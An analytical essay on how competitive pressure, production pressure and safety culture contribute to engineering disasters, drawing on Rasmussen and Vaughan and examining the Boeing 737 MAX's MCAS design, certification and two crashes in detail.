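# Competitive Pressure and Corporate Culture as Causes of Engineering Disasters: The 737 MAX and Similar Cases

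## How commercial pressure can lead to an engineering accident

Engineering disasters are accidents in which a designed system, such as an aircraft, a refinery or a spacecraft, fails and kills people or does great damage. Investigators look first for the part that failed, then for the decisions that led to its use. In several of the best-known cases, managers made those decisions while a rival was gaining customers or a project was falling behind schedule.

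The Boeing 737 MAX is the leading recent example. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down without a pilot's command because a sensor was feeding it false data. After its competitor Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing had reworked an old design instead of starting a new one. Writers on industrial safety give similar accounts of the DC-10 airliner, two space shuttles, two BP accidents and self-driving cars. Some now apply these accounts to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether the pressure caused these accidents or was merely present is a separate question, and answering it requires defining some terms.

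### Pressure, culture and margin

A hypothetical company makes brakes for ski lifts. A rival announces a cheaper brake for the coming winter, and two large resorts say they may switch. The company now faces competitive pressure, which is the prospect of losing customers, money or standing to a rival when it influences decisions inside the company. The head of engineering responds by fixing delivery for 1 September and cutting the cold-chamber test from six weeks to two. The engineers are now under production pressure, meaning pressure to meet schedule, output or cost targets, whether those targets are a response to a rival or to something else, such as a bank loan.

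In the second week, a technician notices a hairline crack in a brake shoe. Whether she reports it, how her supervisor responds and whether anyone delays the delivery all depend on the company's safety culture, the shared habits and incentives that determine how an organisation treats hazards, bad news and people who object. The crack reduces the safety margin, which is the distance between how people are running a system and the point at which it fails.

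Organizations can face production pressure even outside a market. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) points out that nonprofit organizations also compete for scarce resources. Laboratories compete for grants, for example, and universities for winning athletic teams. A government agency can therefore be under great pressure to hurry even if it has no commercial competitors, so a space shuttle accident is not necessarily evidence about the effects of market competition.

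Safety culture is the hardest of these terms to define. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason describes an ideal one as lasting "regardless of the leadership's personality or current commercial concerns", and admits that this is hard to achieve. He thinks it is especially hard in industries with few accidents, because people take the absence of accidents for granted. Silbey (2009) reviewed the literature and found that since the 1990s a broken safety culture had become a familiar explanation for technological failures, though sociologists who study disasters tended to be sceptical of it. They have good reason to be, because a bad culture explains nothing if the accident is the only evidence of it. The term is useful when there is a record of bad habits from before the accident, such as test reports that nobody answered or bonuses that depended on meeting a date.

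### Rasmussen's model of drift

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives what is still a standard account of how ordinary pressure leads to danger. Rasmussen starts from the fact that no instruction settles every detail of a job, so people have room to choose how and when they do things. They seldom follow rules to the letter, and he notes that civil servants who want to strike do so by "working to rule", which means following every rule exactly.

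The possible ways of running an operation can be pictured as a field with three edges. The organisation goes bankrupt past one edge, the workload becomes more than staff will bear past another, and the system itself fails past the third. Managers push the organisation away from bankruptcy by pressing for lower costs (the cost gradient), and workers move it away from overload by finding easier ways to work (the effort gradient). Small daily variations in the work, which Rasmussen compares to the jostling of molecules in a gas, let people try things out and keep whatever saves money or trouble. Both gradients lead towards the edge where the system fails, so the organisation migrates that way without anyone intending it.

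Commercial pressure can push an organisation past the limit of safe operation because nobody can see where that limit is. Hazardous systems have several layers of defence, so when somebody breaches one, the others hold and nothing visible happens. The safe limit for one department also depends on which safety margins other departments have already given up. Rasmussen illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes excess truck loads, excess passenger numbers, time pressure from operations managers, the ship's transfer to Zeebrugge and a change in docking procedure. These came from different people at different times, each trying to cut costs in one part of the business, and none of them was in a position to see the combined effect.

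Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, later applied the model to hospitals and explained why each step makes the next one easier. Only an accident shows unambiguously where the point of failure lies, so organisations set their own limit some way short of it. Eventually somebody crosses that limit without causing harm. After enough harmless crossings, the limit shifts outward, and people work routinely in what used to be the margin. A painful, public accident moves it back all at once, and then the gradual shift begins again.

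Their hospital example is a small one. A surgical team anaesthetised a patient before the intensive-care bed the patient would need was free, because staff had got used to starting early and trusting that a bed would become free. That day the patient who was due to leave intensive care got worse, so the team had to call off the operation after its own patient had been anaesthetised.

If Rasmussen's model is right, some common remedies are less effective than they seem. He expected that when a company removes the "root cause" of one accident, something else will set off a similar one later, because the organisation is still working at the boundary of safe operation. Extra margin tends to disappear as people adapt to it, and safety campaigns work only while they counteract the other pressures. He had more hope for finding the boundary and making it visible to the people who work near it.

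The model is a diagram without units, though, so it cannot show how close a given company is to failure. Rasmussen supports it with court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Because he selected only disasters, these cases cannot show how many organisations drifted towards failure and stopped in time. He also blames all four on a drive for cost-effectiveness "in an aggressive, competitive environment". Chernobyl may well have drifted, but it was a Soviet state power station and had no competitors for its customers.

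### Why people at the edge do not turn back

Rasmussen explains why organisations drift towards accidents better than he explains why competent people fail to notice the drift. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) draws four mechanisms from research on organisational failure, much of it Vaughan's.

One way commercial pressure can lead to an accident is by shifting the burden of proof. At the start of a project to build a brake, for example, the engineers have to show that the brake is safe before it ships. Under production pressure, this can reverse without anyone announcing it, until a technician who finds a cracked brake shoe has to show that the brake is unsafe before anyone will stop the delivery. The shift matters most when there is little evidence, as is usual with a new machine, because whoever has the burden of proof loses when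 the data are inconclusive.

People also take past success as proof of safety. Suppose the brake has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on any cold morning, which no resort would knowingly accept. It would still have about a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) of getting through fifty cold mornings without a failure. A clean run would have to last about 300 mornings before its probability fell below 1 in 20, and even that assumes that the mornings are all alike and that nobody has trimmed anything in the meantime. A near miss is even weaker evidence of safety. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's example of a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Feynman argued that the design had already failed, because the beam was never meant to crack, and that the crack's limited depth did not show a safety factor of three.

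Information can also fail to reach the people who make decisions. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it can happen without anyone trying to hide anything. Large organisations divide work among specialists who sit in different buildings and use different jargon, and summaries for executives have to leave things out. Rules that require wider circulation of documents can make the problem worse, because the paper piles up and people stop reading it.

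The last mechanism is the loss of independent oversight. Rasmussen describes this happening in shipping during the depressed market of the 1980s. Shipowners gained influence over classification societies, the private bodies that inspect and certify ships, while competition neutralised the insurers and national authorities who might otherwise have pushed back. Under a related arrangement, delegated oversight, a company's own employees do part of the regulator's checking. This is not corrupt in itself, and the employees often know the machine better than any official could, but a regulator who relies solely on the company for information cannot challenge what the company leaves out.

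### Drift or calculation

Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to treat a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. She developed the idea in her study of the *Challenger* shuttle. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the disaster first looked to her like "a typical case of misconduct". She changed her mind when she found in the archives that actions the official commission had called rule violations had followed NASA's rules.

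Vaughan had expected to find the amoral calculator, a manager who knowingly accepts a danger in the expectation of gain. Such a manager breaks a rule whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. People usually turn to this explanation first, perhaps because it gives them someone to blame. Vaughan found little direct support for it. In one set of 17 case studies that she cites, only two showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. However, these were cases of misconduct by public bodies, and a manager who does calculate has good reason not to write the calculation down, so the figure is weak evidence about private firms.

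Normalization and calculation would leave different records in the brake company's files. A memo that calls the crack "within tolerance", cites a test and carries the signatures the procedure requires would suggest normalization, if similar memos had accepted slightly smaller cracks in earlier years. A message asking colleagues to keep the crack out of the file until the resorts have signed would suggest calculation, as would telling the customer one thing and a colleague another. Documents from the time are much better evidence than later interviews, because by then everyone knows the outcome.

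Whether people under commercial pressure followed the rules does not show whether they knowingly did wrong, because they may have written the rules themselves. Even people who break a rule they know about may not think they are doing wrong. Vaughan describes executives in the heavy electrical equipment industry who knew that price fixing was illegal but did not see it as deviant, because everyone in their trade did it.

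A larger fine may deter a manager who takes fines into account, but it does little to deter one who sincerely believes that nothing is wrong. In that case, Vaughan recommends changing the information passed up the organisation and matching its goals to its resources.

In his review of Vaughan's book, Allinson argues that this explanation excuses people. He objects that the word "mistake" hides a series of deliberate choices by senior people who did not put safety first, and that following the reporting rules is a poor defence when lives are at stake. The disagreement depends partly on which people are being judged. Vaughan's evidence is strongest for the engineers and managers who assessed the hardware. She denies that the executives above them intended harm either, but a calculating executive need not intend harm, only accept a known danger for the sake of something else. Cutting a safety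 budget is much closer to that than misjudging a component is. One accident can involve both kinds of conduct at different levels of the same organisation. Vaughan agrees that people must answer for the harm they cause.

### When hurry counts as a cause

Deadline pressure before a failure does not by itself show that the pressure caused the failure, because nearly every company works under such pressure. If 95 of every 100 large engineering projects run under deadline pressure, then about 95 of every 100 failures will occur in projects that had it, even if the pressure does no harm.

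Hindsight makes the link between commercial pressure and accidents look stronger than it is. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how investigators tend to focus on what an operator did wrong and neglect what made sense at the time. The same applies to managers, whose routine emails about schedules read very differently after a fatal accident. Rasmussen adds that after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule, because people also break such rules in normal work.

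Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, count permanent rush among the organisational conditions that precede disasters, and they attribute accidents to several contributing causes rather than one root cause. That seems right, but a case history must still establish what the rush contributed. The ski-lift brake, for example, might fail in January because a supplier had forged a steel certificate. If six weeks in the cold chamber would not have exposed the bad steel, the deadline did not cause the failure. But if the brake failed from a crack that reliably appears in the fourth week of testing, the deadline was a cause, because the company would otherwise have run that week and seen the crack. The case history therefore needs evidence both that the pressure led to a particular decision and that the decision led to the failure.

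Four questions bring that evidence out, and they apply to every case.

1. What was the pressure? The answer should name a rival, a date or a budget, and should rest on documents from before the accident.
2. Which technical decision did it change? This question carries most of the causal claim. A good answer identifies an alternative that engineers had in front of them and shows that cost or time was the reason they did not take it.
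3. Who objected, and what became of the objection? Objections show what people knew at the time, which helps to separate normalization from calculation. They need some care, because large projects that end well have dissenters too.
4. Which check failed? It may have been a test, an internal review or a regulator. Often it was the response to a warning event, meaning a test result, incident or first accident that reveals the fault before the later disaster, while there is still time to ground the aircraft or shut the plant.

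## How rivalry with Airbus shaped the design of the 737 MAX

### Boeing after the merger

Many accounts of the 737 MAX begin in 1997, when Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas, its main American rival. Although Boeing was the buyer, its priorities changed, according to Larcker and Tayan's *Boeing 737 MAX*. McDonnell Douglas had emphasised financial performance, while Boeing had put engineering quality first. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. In 2001 the company moved its headquarters from Seattle, the home of its airliner division, to Chicago, and its most senior executives no longer worked near the engineers.

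Stonecipher, then Boeing's chief executive, told the *Chicago Tribune* in 2004 that he had meant to change the company's culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He added that Boeing was a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money. The remark is useful evidence because he made it long before the crashes. Still, a chief executive can announce a new culture without changing how engineers respond to a bad test result. Stonecipher also left in 2005, six years before Boeing launched the MAX.

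The fullest documentary record is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, and their argument is often one-sided, but they quote internal emails and presentations at length. Current and former employees told them that schedules and costs had gradually displaced technical considerations. These employees came forward after the crashes, but some documents from the time are consistent with their account. In July 2012 Boeing recorded cutting 2,000 working hours from the MAX's avionics regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. It was also considering cutting 3,000 hours from flight-test support and 8,000 from an engineering simulator. It is unknown whether any of those hours would have exposed the fault in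 MCAS.

Critics of Boeing's finances usually cite the economist William Lazonick, who found that the company spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019. The buybacks alone came to more than four times the $10 billion that one analyst estimated in 2011 for developing a new airliner. Boeing had decided to modify the 737 instead before 2013, so these payments cannot explain that decision. They do show that Boeing had money for tests and safety analysis while its engineers were developing the MAX. Lazonick suggests that the payments to shareholders came at the expense of that work. He may be right, but a company can neglect safety analysis without buying back shares, and the totals do not show which tests Boeing would otherwise have run.

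### From a new aircraft to new engines

Airbus launched the A320neo ("new engine option") in December 2010, promising that its new engines would make the aircraft up to 15 per cent more fuel-efficient. Larcker and Tayan put fuel at 15 to 20 per cent of an airline's costs, so the new engines could cut total costs by roughly 2 or 3 per cent. That is a large advantage in a business where many passengers will switch airlines over a very small difference in fare.

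Boeing's managers were sceptical at first. On 14 January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran the airliner division, told employees that Airbus would find the change harder than it expected. He doubted that Boeing would put new engines on the 737, because it was hard to make a business case for it, and he thought the right answer was probably a new small airliner towards the end of the decade. Boeing had been studying a replacement for the 737 since 2005 under the name Project Yellowstone. Albaugh still preferred a new design more than thirteen years after the merger, which is evidence against blaming the merger for everything, although his reasons were commercial and he did not mention safety.

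Boeing changed its mind under pressure from a customer, American Airlines. According to a *New York Times* account that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure relies on, Gerard Arpey of American telephoned Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, in the spring of 2011 to say that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. On 20 July Airbus announced that American had ordered 260 aircraft of the A320 family, half of them A320neos. American also committed to buying 100 current-model 737s and 100 with new engines, although Boeing had not yet confirmed that it would build the re-engined version. Boeing launched that version on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft, and Albaugh now praised it in the press release.

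Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, estimated at the time that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. Time probably mattered at least as much. Larcker and Tayan give three to five years for a modification and five to nine for a new design. Airbus announced more than 1,200 orders for the A320neo in 2011 alone, and an airline that has just bought a fleet will not need another for years. The MAX entered service in May 2017, five years and nine months after its launch. That is within the range for a new aircraft, though a new aircraft might also have run late.

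The link between competitive pressure and this decision is very well documented. The rival and the customer are both known, the dates are close together, and Boeing had an alternative that the head of its airliner division had favoured seven months earlier. Competitive pressure does not make the decision reckless. Manufacturers routinely update designs that have worked for decades, and new designs have dangers of their own. In January 2013 regulators grounded Boeing's 787, a new design that had recently entered service, after two battery fires. Investigators later found that its certification, like the MAX's, had relied on flawed safety assumptions.

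### How MCAS worked

Boeing built the 737 low to the ground because, when it designed the aircraft in the 1960s, passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. On the 737 NG (Next Generation), the version before the MAX, the engines cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 28 on the 787. The larger engines Boeing needed to match Airbus would not fit in the same place.

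Longer landing gear would have made room for the engines. But Larcker and Tayan explain that the gear is attached to the wings and folds into the fuselage, so Boeing would have had to redesign both and retrain pilots. Boeing instead lengthened only the nose gear, by about eight inches, and mounted the engines further forward and higher.

The new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle of attack tended to raise the nose further. A related problem occurred in the wind-up turn, a high-speed manoeuvre that manufacturers must demonstrate to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. As pilots pulled back on the control column, its resistance slackened, but the FAA requires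 the force to change smoothly. Engineers first considered vortex generators, which are small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so the engineers turned to software.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser throughout a flight to raise or lower the nose. When MCAS detected a high angle of attack, it tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down. The original design also required a high G-force, the load that people feel in a hard turn, so MCAS would act only at high speed, in conditions that airliners do not normally meet. That version could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees.

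After the MAX first flew in January 2016, test pilots found that it also handled badly at lower speeds when close to a stall, so on 30 March the programme's leaders approved a new version of MCAS that could act at those speeds. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. MCAS had been meant for a rare manoeuvre, but it could now act during an ordinary climb after take-off.

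Every MAX carried two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one at a time and switched sides from flight to flight. If the sensor in use wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots could trim the nose back up, but MCAS could push it down again while the false reading continued. Birds and ground equipment can damage these sensors. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases of such damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s.

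Boeing had already fitted a more cautiously designed MCAS to the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure compares that design with the 737 MAX's.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
| Number of pushes | One per activation | Repeated |
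| Power to lower the nose | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Carry out the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

Any one of the tanker's features would have given the MAX a wider safety margin. Boeing built both aircraft, so it is hard to blame the MAX's single sensor on the company's culture alone. The designs may differ partly because the Air Force had different requirements from the MAX's customers.

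### Why Boeing could rely on one sensor

When engineers certify an airliner, they list how each system could fail and rate how bad each failure would be. The worse the effect, the less likely the failure must be. The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one that would be expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Under its guidance, no single broken part should be able to cause such a failure. Failures with lower ratings face weaker requirements, and if the rating is low enough, a system may depend on one sensor.

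The rating depends on what the pilots do, because an unwanted push from MCAS does little harm if they stop it at once but can destroy the aircraft if they do not. Boeing assumed that pilots would treat it as a runaway stabiliser, in which the electric motor suddenly drives the stabiliser towards the end of its travel. Pilots know this emergency well and can stop it with two switches that cut off the motor's power. Following FAA guidance, Boeing also assumed that they would respond within four seconds. It therefore gave an unwanted activation a rating too low to require a second sensor.

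Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption almost from the start. On 1 November 2012 an engineer wrote to two test pilots about recent simulator trials. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, had reacted in about four seconds, but the other had taken more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether pilots who had been trained on the system, or at least knew about it, would react quickly enough to justify the rating "hazardous", or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic". Two pilots are a tiny sample, but the rating required nearly every airline crew to succeed, and one of Boeing's own test pilots had failed. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents on MCAS from 2015 to 2018, and it is not known to have given any of them to the FAA.

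The trials were also easier than the real emergency would be. A runaway stabiliser does not normally trigger many other warnings, but a faulty angle-of-attack sensor can also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and produce false speed and altitude readings. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to MCAS and all these alerts together. It examined three flights on which MCAS had acted on false data, including one that landed safely, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of them.

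The regulator is partly to blame for the four seconds. After the crashes, the FAA set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which looked for studies to support the guidance on reaction times and found none. Rivalry with Airbus does not explain the guidance, which was not written for the MAX, but it might explain why Boeing did not act on its own contrary evidence, since a catastrophic rating would have meant redesigning MCAS. That is an inference from Boeing's incentives, though, and the 2012 email does not mention cost.

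Boeing had good reason to reconsider the rating when it gave MCAS wider authority in 2016, but it later acknowledged to the FAA that it had not repeated its analysis of single and multiple failures after the change. Several engineers did ask about sensor failures. In December 2015 one had written, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his own trimming, the same engineer recommended a closer look. When another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague replied incorrectly that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided that other systems would react to a faulty sensor, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison and that it did not need to be redesigned.

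These exchanges most closely match the shift in the burden of proof. Engineers who doubted the design had to show that it was dangerous, and they had little data to do so. The people at the June meeting do not look like amoral calculators, because they gave technical reasons and seem to have believed them. They also noted that the small changes they had agreed on would need no further flight testing, which suggests production pressure but does not prove it. Normalization of deviance fits imperfectly, because there was no series of failures, each slightly worse than the last, that people had learned to accept.

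Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two leaders who approved the 2016 version of MCAS. He told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could act repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised directly. He had an obvious motive to say this after the crashes, but if his account is true, it is a clear example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

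### Simulator training and the schedule

Airlines that already flew the 737 NG wanted to move their pilots to the MAX cheaply. The FAA sorts the extra training these pilots need into five levels. Level A can mean reading a bulletin, Level B includes lectures and computer lessons, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, with a limit of 16 hours. Teal agreed in his interview that this "was a design objective", and Boeing set it before its engineers had settled the plane's design.

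In a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Boeing could have afforded the rebate. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made between $12 million and $15 million on each MAX, so the rebate would have taken about 7 or 8 per cent of that. Boeing may have worried more about having to withdraw its promise to other airlines that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course. It had announced this in July 2014, two years before the FAA gave even provisional approval. In February 2015 the 737's chief technical pilot warned that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were not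 enough simulators.

The rivalry's clearest effect on the design was the omission of synthetic airspeed, a speed that a computer calculates independently as a check on the measured one. The 787 had such a system, and in 2013 an engineer suggested adding it to the MAX. Managers refused for commercial reasons, because the system would add cost and might lead to simulator training. It is less clear that this decision contributed to the crashes. Synthetic airspeed could have helped pilots recognise a false speed reading, but it would not necessarily have stopped MCAS.

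Boeing also kept an old warning system. Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had a central display that lists faults and helps pilots prioritize them. FAA rules required modern alerts on the MAX unless Boeing obtained an exception. In a June 2012 presentation, a Boeing employee warned that full compliance would mean "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and would significantly affect training. The presentation proposed telling the FAA that compliance was impractical and asked finance staff for help on "how to structure our cost story". The FAA granted the exception. Some experts think the newer system might have reduced the pilots' confusion on the two flights that crashed. This link to the crashes is stronger than the one for synthetic airspeed, although nobody has tested the newer system on those crews.

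Boeing's aim of minimising pilot training did the most damage by keeping information from pilots. In March 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' operations manual. Yet the engineer who wrote the 2012 email had asked about pilots who knew the system. Boeing thus kept a hazard rating that depended on pilots responding quickly, but withheld information that might have helped them do so. Better information might still not have been enough. By the second crash Boeing had described MCAS to the airlines, and Larcker and Tayan report that the pilots switched the system off as instructed. The pilots then could not move the stabiliser by hand because the force on the tail was too great. In January 2020 Boeing itself recommended simulator training for the MAX.

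Almost every account of Boeing's haste mentions the countdown clocks that managers kept in conference rooms. Larcker and Tayan add that technical reviews took place in the same rooms. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, called the clock an "excitement generator" and said that it also reminded staff of the schedule. Engineers recalled producing drawings at about twice the normal pace. After the first flight, Boeing gave Teal stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

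All this is good evidence of production pressure, but it does not show that the pressure changed a particular decision. According to Leverkuhn, the clocks counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Both were over by the end of January 2016, so the clocks cannot have hurried the approval of the more powerful MCAS in March. The certification deadline may have. By then Boeing had a flying aircraft and a long list of customers, and changing the wings or tail would have taken far longer than changing the software.

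### The comparison with Airbus

Rivalry alone does not explain the design of the MAX. Airbus was competing for the same customers in the same years, and it also put new engines on an old aircraft without running into similar trouble. According to Larcker and Tayan, the A320 was about two decades younger than the 737 and stood higher off the ground, so Airbus could fit larger engines without significant redesign. Boeing had to move the 737's engines, deal with the change in handling, and then persuade regulators and airlines that the result was still much the same aircraft.

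So the same strategy used up far more of Boeing's safety margin. Neither company had planned this. Boeing's designers had good reasons to build a low aircraft in the 1960s, and Airbus's designers did not need to foresee the engines of 2010 when they chose the A320's height. Airbus may have had a better safety culture as well, but the comparison cannot establish that, because its managers never had to choose between an awkward engine position and losing years to a competitor.

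Boeing was also under more pressure than Airbus. Airbus chose when to launch the A320neo, while Boeing had to respond after Airbus had begun taking orders and one of Boeing's most loyal customers was leaving. Boeing was both behind its rival and working with an aircraft that sat low to the ground, and a comparison of only two companies cannot separate the effects of these problems. The comparison does rule out the simplest causal claim, that competition by itself makes manufacturers build unsafe aircraft.

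Rivalry with Airbus was a cause of the crashes in the narrower sense that they would probably not have happened without it. Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have continued towards a new small airliner, as Albaugh expected, and would not have needed this version of MCAS. The rivalry also explains why Boeing wanted the MAX to seem so familiar to pilots, and the documents on synthetic airspeed and crew alerts connect that wish to particular design decisions.

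MCAS's reliance on a single sensor is much harder to trace to competition with Airbus. The MAX already carried a second sensor, and after the crashes Boeing planned to make MCAS use both through a software update, so saving the price of a part cannot have been the reason. Perhaps comparing two sensors would have reopened the question of pilot training, because pilots might have needed to know what the aircraft would do when the readings disagreed. But the reasons engineers recorded in June 2016 were technical and mistaken. Boeing could have launched the MAX in the same month, for the same customers, with an MCAS that checked both sensors and pushed the nose down only once.

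## What Boeing and its regulator knew before the second 737 MAX crash

When the FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, some Boeing employees had already seen signs of the faults that would cause two crashes. At least four of the employees who knew about the ten-second response in the 2012 simulator trial represented the FAA in their jobs, as did the engineer who asked about a single sensor failure in 2015. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of the four told the agency about the trial.

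### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA delegates some of its oversight to Boeing employees called authorised representatives, who confirm that designs meet the agency's rules. One of them was among the engineers who questioned MCAS in June 2016, but he did not pass his concerns on to the FAA.

Boeing's wish to save money affected what the FAA learned about MCAS as early as June 2013. Employees agreed to describe it as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system, because presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". Another Boeing record of the same discussion mentions cost. An authorised representative agreed to the plan, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the representative told the FAA why. These documents are good evidence about motive because they date from five years before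 the first crash. They do not show that anyone thought MCAS was dangerous, and the 2013 version was weaker and acted only at high speed.

Within hours of Boeing's decision to make MCAS stronger and let it act at low speed, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. It is unclear whether anyone at Boeing coordinated the request with the redesign. According to a Union College library guide, a jury later acquitted the pilot of deceiving an FAA training official. The FAA had also made itself easy to mislead. The international panel that reviewed the certification found that information about MCAS was split among groups that had little contact with each other, so few people at the agency could see what the whole system did.

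In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about "undue pressure". More than 520 people took part, and 39 per cent of those who answered the question said they had experienced it, four-fifths of them more than once. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion between their two roles. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later pointed out that 97 per cent understood how to report undue pressure. However, 29 per cent of respondents worried about what would happen if they did.

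The survey is better evidence about Boeing's safety culture than most of what employees said after the crashes, because Boeing itself ran it while certifying the MAX. But it does not connect the pressure to MCAS, and without a figure from another manufacturer it is hard to know how unusual 39 per cent is.

Delegation was only part of the problem, because FAA managers had also sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from February 2020, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry and 49 per cent expected that safety concerns would go unaddressed. They responded after both crashes, which may have influenced their answers.

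### The alert that worked on fewer than a fifth of the aircraft

Every MAX was supposed to have an alert to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, so it was inoperative on more than 80 per cent of the fleet.

Boeing later blamed its supplier, Collins Aerospace, but Boeing had itself tested and approved the software in July 2015 without noticing the error. It discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. It decided to postpone the correction until 2020, when it planned to introduce a larger model, the MAX 10, and an authorised representative consented. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after discovering the error, it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian low-cost airline, a manual that described the alert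 as if it worked. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with an alert that did not work, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The original error looks like an ordinary mistake, but once Boeing knew about the fault, it chose to put off correcting it for three years. Combining the repair with the MAX 10 was presumably cheaper or more convenient, though the committee cites no document that gives cost as the reason. Normalization of deviance is a plausible explanation for the delay, because Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety and the aircraft seemed to be flying well without it. It is a poor explanation for why Boeing did not notify the airlines, since telling them would have cost very little.

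### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX with a used one rebuilt by Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told them to use the stabiliser's cut-off switches. The pilots trimmed the aircraft by hand for most of the remaining flight and landed safely.

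The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stick shaker, the stabiliser's movement or the switches that had saved the flight. On 29 October a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

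A working alert might have helped on both days. It could have shown the first crew that the sensors disagreed, and a log entry about it might have led mechanics back to the part they had just replaced, although a careless mechanic could still have missed the entry. Boeing's knowledge that the alert did not work is more directly connected to the first crash than anything about the factory or the schedule.

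On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. The aircraft had no known faults, but soon after take-off its left sensor began to give false readings, and MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

### What pilots learned between the crashes

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that false sensor data could make the aircraft trim itself nose-down for up to ten seconds at a time, and that this could start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive with much the same instructions. Neither notice named MCAS. Boeing also wrote, in a list of possible warnings, that the disagreement alert would appear "if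 the AOA indicator option is installed", but did not state clearly that most airlines therefore lacked a working alert.

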